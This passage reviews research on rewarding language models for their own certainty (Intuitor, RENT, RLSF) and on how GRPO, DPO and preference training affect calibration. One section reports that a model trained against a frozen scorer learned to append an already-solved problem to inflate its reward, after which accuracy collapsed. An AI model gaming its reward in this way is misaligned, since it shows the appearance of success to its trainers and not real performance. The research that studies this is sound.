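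He et al. doubt that entropy explains which models fail. They compared base models with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The base models started with higher entropy but performed worse and collapsed sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty at transition words protected reasoning. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to near zero on the reward-accuracy measure by step 200, while a fine-tuned model of the same size stayed above 80%. He et al. conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine whether sharpening helps. Fine-tuning changes much more than entropy, so the comparison is not clean, but it agrees with a controlled experiment by Rahman et al., in which Llama-3.2-3B improved substantially under majority voting only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, not on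 final solutions to the same problems. Rahman et al. attribute the difference to the model's earlier training and to how well its written steps support its final answer, which fine-tuning on worked reasoning improved.

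## The case that rewarding certainty makes confidence more informative

Zhao and colleagues, who introduced certainty rewards, observe that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems and that their confident answers are more often right. Confidence therefore carries some information about correctness even before a model is trained on the reward. They argue that a model rewarded for confidence will "practice" until its reasoning makes it confident in its answer, partly by changing how it reasons, for example by writing out more steps, and not just by raising the probability of the answer it already preferred. If sound reasoning raises the model's confidence more than unsound reasoning does, right answers should gain more confidence than wrong ones.

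The argument assumes that the starting model's confidence tracks correctness, and concludes that rewarding certainty will make the trained model's confidence more informative. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that optimisation can make confidence stop tracking correctness, so evidence about the starting model doesn't establish the conclusion about the trained one.

### Which tokens track accuracy

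The best test of the premise comes from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the paper on RENT, a method that rewards low entropy averaged over the whole response. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing the tokens over which to measure confidence, including the first part of the response, the last part, the last ten tokens, random tokens and the tokens of the final answer. For each, they calculated how strongly confidence correlated with accuracy on three datasets before training.

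Most of the correlations between confidence and accuracy were positive. Confidence near the end of the response correlated best with accuracy, and confidence in the first part was much less informative. Confidence in the answer tokens alone was also a poor predictor, although the paper's introduction describes those tokens as especially informative. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but answer tokens usually get a probability near 1 once the reasoning has settled the answer, even if the reasoning was bad. Confidence can vary more in the lines just before the answer.

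The paper supports its conclusion with two training runs, one on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and one on MATH500, in which average confidence and accuracy rose together. It treats this as evidence that the two are highly correlated. But both averages can rise even if the model's confident answers are no more likely to be right than its other answers. For example, if mean confidence goes from 0.70 to 0.99 while accuracy goes from 50% to 60%, confidence exceeds accuracy by 39 points instead of 20, and the model may be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

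The researchers took the risk of overconfidence seriously, so they tested accuracy on five benchmarks with six instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared RENT with a reward for correct formatting alone. On the thirty problems of AIME 2024, RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.0% to 27.0%, while the formatting reward raised it to 15.6%. On GSM8K, RENT raised accuracy by half a percentage point, slightly less than the formatting reward did. Except on GSM8K, the researchers trained the models on the test questions, though without the answers.

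These results make it unlikely that RENT severely damaged the models in these runs. But they don't show how confident the 7-billion-parameter model was in the 73% of AIME answers it still got wrong, and the paper reports no ECE.

### What Intuitor learned

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven responses each, and the main runs lasted 58 updates, about one pass through the data. The paper's text gives the weight of the KL penalty as 0.005, but its list of hyperparameters gives 0.0005. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO and a correctness reward under identical settings. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B in percent.

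| Benchmark | Before training | Intuitor | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

The code results are the best evidence that Intuitor changes how a model reasons. Although the training data contained only mathematics, the model began to explain its approach before writing a program. The model trained on correct answers usually went straight to the code. This difference is hard to explain if training only makes the model repeat its most likely answer to each training problem.

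After ten updates, the Intuitor model already scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on its mathematics test, slightly above its final scores. The remaining 48 updates continued to reward certainty without improving either score, although code accuracy kept rising for a while.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked how much correctness varied among the responses to each problem. This variation would shrink towards zero if the model were settling on one answer per problem. It shrank to about the same level under Intuitor as under the correctness reward, so there is no sign that Intuitor narrowed the model's answers more than the correctness reward did, at least over a run this short. The larger models they tried, up to 14 billion parameters, also gained accuracy after some changes to the training recipe.

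### Right and wrong answers on MATH500

The most direct evidence that confidence became more informative is a comparison of self-certainty scores on MATH500. Zhao and colleagues split each model's responses, from Intuitor and GRPO, into right and wrong, then used a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the right ones tended to rank higher in self-certainty. Intuitor had the lower p-value and the larger effect size, so its self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better. Average self-certainty rose under both kinds of training and was higher with Intuitor.

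This measures discrimination. The U statistic counts the pairs in which a right answer outscores a wrong one, so dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC. One common effect size for the test, the rank-biserial correlation, is twice the AUROC minus 1. It is 0.25 for the ten invented answers used earlier, where the right answer scored higher in 15 of 24 pairs. Raising every score by the same amount leaves these numbers unchanged, so Intuitor could be the most confident model and still do best on the test.

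Calibration isn't defined for raw self-certainty scores. A response might score 24 from one model and 55 from another, and neither number is a probability of being right. To compute an ECE, a researcher would first have to convert the scores into probabilities, using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. That conversion is more useful when the scores rank answers well, so the MATH500 result offers some support here, but it isn't evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate.

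Intuitor was compared with a model trained with GRPO. Beating that model doesn't show an improvement over the model before training, because GRPO may itself have made confidence less informative. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO narrowed the gap in average probability between right and wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

But the gap can narrow without the ranking getting worse. For example, a model might give its preferred answer 0.90 on one two-choice question and 0.55 on another, a gap of 0.35. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.99 and 0.60, which widens the gap to 0.39. Raising them to the sixth power instead gives nearly 1.00 and 0.77, which narrows it to 0.23. The two questions stay in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged, but on a plot of probabilities mild sharpening can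 look like better separation and strong sharpening like worse separation.

### The opposite result on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, repeated the comparison on programming problems and got the opposite result. Two of them had also worked on Intuitor, so the result did not come from a rival group. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from the long solutions of a much stronger one, and sampled eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem after 105 steps. The model trained with a correctness reward (GRPO) separated right programs from wrong ones better than the model trained on self-certainty. This held for all four measures of certainty they tried. Models trained on the other three measures also separated programs less well than the GRPO model.

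Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in certainty between right and wrong programs to training, which they say raised certainty equally for both. That can't be the full explanation, because they measured the gap with the rank-biserial correlation, which wouldn't change if every program's certainty rose by the same amount. Some wrong programs must have moved above right ones in the certainty ranking.

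The two experiments differ in several ways, including the subject, the starting model and the KL penalty, which Jin and colleagues left out by default. The stage of training seems the most important difference to check, because the certainty-trained models had deteriorated by step 100. Their responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the GRPO model still wrote about 5,300. Intuitor's main runs ended after 58 updates, with accuracy still close to its peak. Certainty rewards may improve discrimination early in training and destroy it later, but two snapshots of different models aren't enough to tell. Repeating the test every ten steps within one run would settle the question.

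### A frozen scorer and a moving one

The previous calculations suggested that a reward recomputed from the current model is more dangerous than a fixed one, because each gain in confidence increases the next reward. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment. They used 224 responses per update to train one model with self-certainty scores from a frozen copy of the starting model and another with scores from the model itself as it changed.

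The frozen scorer failed around update 100, when the model learned to append a second problem that it had already solved to its answer. The frozen copy assigned high certainty to this extra text, which raised the average score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with the moving scorer remained stable, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

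The two findings concern different failures. A frozen scorer has fixed weaknesses, and a model with enough training will learn to exploit them. A moving scorer may avoid those weaknesses but provides no fixed reference to keep confidence stable, which is the problem that He and colleagues analysed. A moving scorer also does not reliably stop a model from solving the given problem and then continuing with an unrelated one. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to do this when Zhao and colleagues first applied their original recipe to it, and training with the moving scorer made it worse. They fixed it with a simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem.

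The learning rate matters for the disagreement about Intuitor's stability. Zhao and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then degraded at a rate of 0.000003, but did not degrade at 0.000001. Joarder and colleagues' model of the same size collapsed at the higher rate, so that result may partly reflect a setting that Intuitor's developers had already found unsafe. The higher rate doesn't explain the collapses that Rahman and colleagues saw at the lower one.

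Accuracy has since collapsed in longer runs with the moving scorer on other models. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

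One of the paper's examples bears on the idea that a model becomes more certain by reasoning more carefully. On a problem about divisors, the model's final version repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had calculated 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same response. Its self-certainty on the problem was 101.60, up from 93.74 at the checkpoint with the best accuracy. The extra checking made the text more predictable without correcting the omission.

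Lu and colleagues still think self-certainty is worth using, but not as a simple average. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of each response's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, and accuracy ended near 60%. Their own method sorts each response's tokens by certainty, divides them into ten overlapping or separate windows, and counts one response as better than another only if it wins in at least eight windows. A response earns the reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others eligible for comparison. In one comparison with other ways of filtering responses, the method's accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, while Intuitor's peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. This is decent evidence that averaging certainty discards usable information, but Lu and colleagues measured accuracy,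 so it doesn't show whether their method improves calibration.

### RLSF and its calibration results

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF), a method explicitly intended to improve both a model's reasoning and the calibration of its probability estimates.

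1. For each question, a frozen model takes its ten most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily, which produces ten different solutions.
2. The researchers add the words "So the answer is" to make the model state its answer, then find that answer in the original solution.
3. They measure confidence by the top-two gap between token probabilities, averaged over the answer.
4. They rank the ten solutions by this gap and turn the ranking into pairs, with the more confident solution preferred.
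5. They either train a separate reward model on the pairs and optimise the language model against it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), or train the language model on the pairs directly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

RLSF relies on confidence in the answer tokens, which tracked accuracy poorly in the RENT study. RLSF's results are compatible with that finding because it only compares solutions to the same question, and ten solutions that start differently may vary enough in quality for the answer tokens to reflect it. When van Niekerk and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of mathematical solutions, the models agreed with human rankings 76% and 81% of the time. Reward models trained on human preferences agreed about 97% of the time, but chance would be 50%, so the confidence ranking clearly contains some information about quality.

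The table gives their main results in percent. ECE measures the calibration of the answer tokens' probabilities, or of the chosen option's probability in multiple-choice tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy: before, PPO, DPO | ECE: before, PPO, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 96.96, 97.04, 97.05 | 16.12, 5.12, 18.83 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46, 61.13, 59.79 | 25.12, 19.64, 30.91 |
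| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.67, 58.62, 50.73 | 42.86, 41.92, 38.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.44, 78.06, 71.62 | 20.75, 18.35, 25.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.57, 88.14, 84.74 | 12.24, 12.54, 17.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.12, 98.83, 96.13 | 7.43, 7.81, 10.52 |

The ECE fell in four of the six cases with PPO and rose slightly in the other two, but it rose in five of the six with DPO, even though both versions were trained on the same kind of ranking. So the claim that RLSF improves calibration applies at most to the PPO version. The PPO version compared well with ordinary training on a reward model built from human preferences, which left Qwen with an ECE of 51.24 on GSM8K and Gemma with 17.83.

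#### Too much confidence or too little

The paper doesn't report how much of the calibration error comes from overconfidence and how much from underconfidence. The split matters here, and it can be partly worked out. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, so any ECE above that share must come from underconfidence.

On ARC Easy, Gemma got only 3.04% of the questions wrong before training, but its ECE was 16.12. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 13.08 points came from underconfidence. Its mean confidence was therefore at most about 87% before training, and it was at least about 92% after PPO. The largest improvement in the paper came from making an underconfident model more confident, as one would expect from a certainty reward. This improved calibration, but it is little evidence of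 what happens to a model that is already overconfident. DPO's ECE on the same test was also mostly underconfidence, at least 15.88 of its 18.83 points, so the increase there did not come from inflated confidence.

Phi-2's results illustrate Ma and colleagues' concern that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. With PPO, its accuracy rose by 6.67 points and its ECE fell by 5.48. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence rose slightly, from 79.58% to 80.77%, so the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. On the same assumption, DPO raised mean confidence by 11.12 points, to 90.70%, but accuracy by only 5.33 points, so ECE rose.

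Van Niekerk and colleagues count Qwen on GSM8K among the substantial improvements. Accuracy rose by 4.95 points, but the ECE fell by only 0.94, which is small for a test with about 1,300 questions. If Qwen was initially overconfident throughout and its confidence had not changed, the ECE would have dropped to about 37.9. It ended at 41.92, so the training must have also changed confidence in a way that offset most of the benefit of higher accuracy. After PPO, accuracy and ECE add up to 100.54, so at least 0.54 points of the ECE were underconfidence. The rest is probably mostly overconfidence, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm that.

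Qwen's result on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, is more favourable to RLSF. ECE fell by 2.40 points while accuracy fell by 1.38, so rising accuracy cannot explain the better calibration. The paper also gives an example of a commonsense multiple-choice question, the type of task used for Phi-2, that the model answered wrongly both before and after training. Its probability for the wrong option fell from 0.993 to 0.712, and its probability for the right one rose from 0.004 to 0.138. Direct sharpening would have moved both numbers the other way, though a single example is weak evidence.

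#### Why RLSF may avoid runaway confidence

A likely reason is that RLSF collects its rankings once, from a frozen model. The trained model's growing confidence doesn't affect its reward, so RLSF resembles the fixed-reward case, in which confidence settles below 100%. In the PPO version, the reward is even less directly tied to confidence because a reward model scores the text of a solution. The language model can get a higher score by writing the way confident solutions were written, without giving its answer a higher probability.

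Intuitor's scorer was also frozen, but the model learned to exploit it by update 100. A learned reward model can have weaknesses too, so RLSF's results may depend on stopping before the language model exploits them. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest applying RLSF in successive rounds, with each trained model producing the rankings for the next. But they warn that over several rounds, a self-rewarding loop could produce highly confident reasoning that drifts away from what people want. The confidence gained in one round would influence the rewards in the next, feedback that a single round avoids.

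## Whether the certainty reward or reinforcement learning in general is to blame

Certainty rewards may be one case of a wider problem. A correctness reward gives a right answer the same score whether the model was sure or guessing, and a wrong answer gets nothing either way. If models become overconfident because the reward doesn't depend on how accurate their confidence is, then switching to a correctness reward won't keep them calibrated.

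### Why a correctness reward also favours certainty

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected correctness reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This increases linearly with q, so the model does best by answering A every time. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers instead maximises their average log-probability, 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.7, where confidence equals accuracy. The table uses illustrative calculations to compare these objectives with a certainty reward.

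| Probability of answering A | Correctness reward, A right on 70% | Correctness reward, A right on 30% | Certainty reward (negative entropy) | Supervised log-likelihood, A right on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.420 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.660 | 0.340 | −0.33 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.304 | −0.06 | −1.39 |

Both rewards favour extreme probabilities, but only the correctness reward depends on which answer is usually right. If a model starts out giving answer A a higher probability than answer B, and A is right on 70% of the questions, either reward makes the model certain of A, with an ECE of 0.30. If A is right on 30%, the correctness reward makes the model certain of B, again with an ECE of 0.30, while the certainty reward makes it certain of A, with an ECE of 0.70.

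A correctness reward doesn't harm calibration on training questions that the model can learn one by one, since its answers there become both certain and right. Calibration gets worse on new questions if the certainty carries over but the accuracy doesn't. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a mild version of this pattern. Averaged over three starting models, correctness training raised accuracy on HotpotQA, the training dataset, by 32.1% relative to the starting level and reduced ECE by 5.2%. On three other datasets, accuracy rose by only 0.3% and ECE got 9.0% worse. Since accuracy barely changed on those datasets, the increase in ECE probably came from higher confidence.

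With GRPO, the pressure from a correctness reward also fades as the model becomes more accurate, while the pressure from a self-certainty reward does not. A model that is right 99% of the time will get all eight answers in a group right about 92% of the time. All eight then get the same reward, so the group produces no advantages.

### Overconfidence after training on human preferences

Reports of overconfidence after reinforcement learning predate the certainty rewards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report and a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tends to make models overconfident. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. One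 suspected cause of the overconfidence was that this training sharpens the output probabilities.

Leng and colleagues looked at stated confidence instead. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and compared versions from before and after preference training. The scores varied widely before training and were mostly high afterward, with both PPO and DPO. In their own training runs on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

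They then tested whether reward models give confident responses higher rewards. They took two copies of the same response, added a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair.

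A reward model with this bias rewards confidence directly, so RLHF is weak evidence about rewards that ignore confidence. The bias may not fully explain the PPO results either. The ordinary PPO runs used prompts without a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had few if any scores to reward. It may have rewarded a confident tone more generally, but the experiment with added scores doesn't test that.

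### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that the training objective determines how reliable a model's confidence is. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the training data distribution to the model's, so if the data represent the task well, the model's probabilities should match real frequencies. PPO and GRPO increase the probability of any output with a positive advantage, however small, and many updates can bring that probability close to 1.

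DPO's loss for a pair of responses is

−ln σ(β ln[r(preferred) / r(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and r is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses and never quite reaches zero, so the model can always reduce it by widening the gap. Nothing in it ties either probability to how often the response is right.

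To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. On the classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

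| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO with a correctness reward | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best for confidence. But these averages don't fully support the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error (ECE) fell under both, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. DPO lowered AUROC, but nearly all of the loss came from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks, the average change was about −0.001.

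Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA without supporting documents, GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.22 points while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191. The paper's results for each tenth of the answers, sorted by confidence, show that mean confidence fell from about 0.72 to 0.50, slightly below the accuracy of 54%. After GRPO, average confidence was 0.011 or less in each of the five least confident tenths and at least 0.959 in each of the five most confident. Yet accuracy was 44% in one of the least confident tenths and only 67% in one of the most confident.

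This is the expected result of the straight-line reward. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right verdict. A model then gets the most reward on average by answering "Yes" whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. More than half of the remaining ECE on TriviaQA, about 0.119 of 0.191, is underconfidence. The correctness reward made confidence more extreme in both directions, so the result is only partly overconfidence.

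The starting model also limits what the experiment can show about reinforcement learning. According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 models already go through GRPO as their last training stage. The experiment therefore has no model from before reinforcement learning to compare against, and it's unclear how much of the initial ECE of 0.163 the earlier GRPO stage caused. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern language models finish with reinforcement learning, and they link this to the models' sharpened confidence. But one of the five models they tested, GLM-4-9B, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks.

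The supervised result is better evidence that calibration can be repaired, since training started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and was poorly calibrated. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions, which preserved its way of reasoning. Training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.09%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.62%. However, this repair requires correct answers, and certainty rewards are meant to remove that requirement.

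### Confidence in an answer that the reasoning has already settled

In an Amazon study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues traced much of the overconfidence to the point at which the answer appears. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, the single token that names the chosen option.

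The models were extremely overconfident both before and after GRPO training, but GRPO lowered their ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 67.49% to 73.67%, and its ECE fell from 29.91% to 24.39%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence would have risen from 97.4% to 98.1%. Confidence had little room to rise further, so higher accuracy accounts for the fall in ECE, as Yaldiz and colleagues also conclude.

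Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from each starting model to see whether any expressed moderate confidence. Depending on the model and task, between 94.62% and 99.85% of the responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce. Even if such responses had been common, a correctness reward would have favoured them only if they were right more often.

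Yaldiz and colleagues then tested where this certainty came from. When a model had chosen one option with near-total confidence, they replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different option on another question from the same dataset. The model switched to the new option in 92.15% to 100% of cases, again with confidence close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore mostly measures how clearly the preceding text points to an option, even if that text is about a different question. They measured only this token, so their results don't show whether GRPO raised agreement among repeated samples.

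The same finding complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 7.36% on CommonsenseQA. The supervised models learned to give the decision token without reasoning first, so no earlier text had settled the answer. Some of their advantage may therefore come from skipping the reasoning rather than from the training objective.

### Changing the entropy while keeping the reward

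An experiment could separate the two causes by keeping the correctness reward fixed and changing only the pressure towards certainty. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added α times the model's average token entropy to the training objective, with α set to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A positive α favours uncertainty and a negative α favours certainty.

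The measure was the average log-probability per token, calculated separately for right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. Ordinary GRPO, with α at 0, raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were stronger with the negative coefficient and weaker with the positive ones. Overconfidence was highest with α at −0.001 and lowest with α at 0.002, and the loss of entropy followed a similar order.

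The run with α at −0.001 is the most relevant to certainty rewards because it combines a correctness reward with a small preference for low entropy. That preference is part of the training objective, whereas RENT scores each response on its entropy, but both push the model towards certainty. So a correctness reward alone makes this model more confident, and adding pressure towards certainty increases its confidence further.

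Four settings can't establish much beyond this, because two unrelated rankings of four would match exactly one time in 24. The researchers chose the coefficients, so this is an experiment and not just an observed correlation, but it doesn't show that lower entropy caused worse calibration. The measure also overlaps with what they changed, because a term that raises entropy will almost automatically lower the average log-probability. The gap between right and wrong responses is more independent evidence, but it can narrow without changing how the responses rank, and the comparison includes neither AUROC nor ECE.

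Another run from the same study suggests that a model can learn from a correctness reward without becoming more certain of every token. The researchers adjusted the coefficient during training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and it ended higher than with ordinary GRPO, where entropy had collapsed.

Whether entropy falls or rises can depend on clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, an unlikely token in a successful response can rise in probability from 0.010 to only 0.012. When researchers raised the upper limit to 28%, unlikely tokens could gain more, and entropy increased instead of collapsing. With the usual limits, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster, and less varied training problems generally lowered it too.

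Tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of falling entropy. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), researchers split the training data by reward and trained on each part for one pass. The entropy of a response's first token was substantially lower after training on the high-reward part. Reinforcing successful responses therefore seems to raise confidence even without a certainty reward, though the size and direction of the overall change depend on the training settings.

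### A calibration reward that GRPO distorts

GRPO can cause overconfidence even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events and rewarded each prediction with the log-probability it gave the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO, or with a related algorithm called RLOO, were well calibrated.

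The paper blames GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose an event occurs 90% of the time, and two responses to the same prompt predict it with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The second response's reward is 0.054 higher when the event occurs and 0.693 lower when it doesn't. Its average reward is therefore 0.021 lower, so training on the raw rewards, without the division, favours the accurate prediction.

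In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of 1 and −1. The overconfident response then gets an advantage of 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, an average of 0.8. The rare large loss no longer outweighs the frequent small gains, so the prediction moves towards 1.

"Reinforcement learning in general" is too broad an explanation, because PPO and RLOO used the same reward without the same result. But the experiment involved explicit probability forecasts, and the straight-line calculation showed that a correctness reward favours certainty even without the division. Using PPO with a correctness reward would therefore not be enough to keep a model calibrated.

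### Direct comparisons of the two rewards

In the programming experiment by Jin and colleagues, the certainty rewards raised certainty much more than the correctness reward did. Over about 100 steps, the correctness reward reduced trajectory entropy, the negative of the average log-probability of the tokens written, from 1.05 to 0.92, while the certainty rewards reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.21. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to 24.5 with the correctness reward and to between 30.6 and 36.2 with the certainty rewards.

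In this experiment, most of the increase in token-level confidence came from the certainty rewards. This fits He and colleagues' observation that entropy fell faster when rewards were based on majority voting than when they were based on correct answers. Jin and colleagues did not convert certainty into probabilities of being right, so the size of the calibration error is unknown.

A comparison on cybersecurity questions is more favourable to Intuitor. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO or Intuitor and measured the risk of error among each model's most confident answers to CyberMetric, a 500-question set. They ranked the answers by self-certainty and by Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), a token-probability measure that gives more weight to relevant parts of the text. They consider SAR more objective because self-certainty is Intuitor's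 own reward.

| Most confident share of answers | SAR: 5%, 10%, 20% | Self-certainty: 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.04, 60.41, 51.20 | 45.30, 47.04, 45.94 |
| GRPO | 36.67, 39.99, 38.27 | 20.35, 30.72, 34.47 |
| Intuitor | 28.30, 25.42, 24.87 | 24.94, 19.63, 18.22 |

Intuitor beat GRPO in five of the six comparisons, and both improved on the starting model. This is evidence against the view that a certainty reward always makes confidence less useful than a correctness reward does. But the top 5% contains only 25 answers, and the score also depends on accuracy, which both methods raised considerably. Ma, Lee and colleagues still regard Intuitor as risky because, under SAR, its risk rises as the selection narrows from the top 20% to the top 5%, even though its most confident answers should be its safest.

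The table below lists the main comparisons, including those from earlier sections.

| Study | Starting model tested | Correctness reward | Certainty reward | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No | GRPO | Intuitor | Ranking of right and wrong answers: Intuitor better |
| Jin and colleagues | No | GRPO | Four rewards | Ranking of right and wrong programs: GRPO better |
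| Ma, Lee and colleagues | Yes | GRPO | Intuitor | Risk among the most confident answers: Intuitor better in five of six cases |
| Van Niekerk and colleagues | Yes | None | RLSF | ECE: lower in four of six cases with PPO, higher in five of six with DPO |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | GRPO | None | ECE lower, AUROC about the same |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Yes | GRPO | None | ECE lower in all twelve cases |
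| *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* | Yes | RLVR | None | ECE and AUROC better on the training dataset, worse on others |
| Roy and colleagues | Yes | GRPO | Intuitor, TTRL | Accuracy only |

None of these studies reports ECE or a Brier score for the same model before training, after correctness training and after certainty training. No one seems to have published measurements of stated confidence after training with Intuitor, EM-RL or TTRL either. The comparisons that include both rewards measure ranking or risk, and their results conflict. Ma, Wen and colleagues measure overconfidence with PCE and find that correctness training increases it, but they don't test a certainty reward.

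The closest evidence on stated confidence comes from a model trained with a correctness reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this model had an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. In a second test on unfamiliar questions, its accuracy was 53.9% and both scores were 0.46. In both tests, ECE and the Brier score equal the share of wrong answers to two decimal places, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. A certainty reward could hardly raise that model's stated confidence, though it could worsen other models' calibration.

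The missing measurement could be made with existing training methods. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, Intuitor and TTRL in the same setup. The smallest model would be a poor choice for comparing calibration, because its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.4% to 33.8% with GRPO but fell to zero with TTRL, and that gap alone would make ECE differ.

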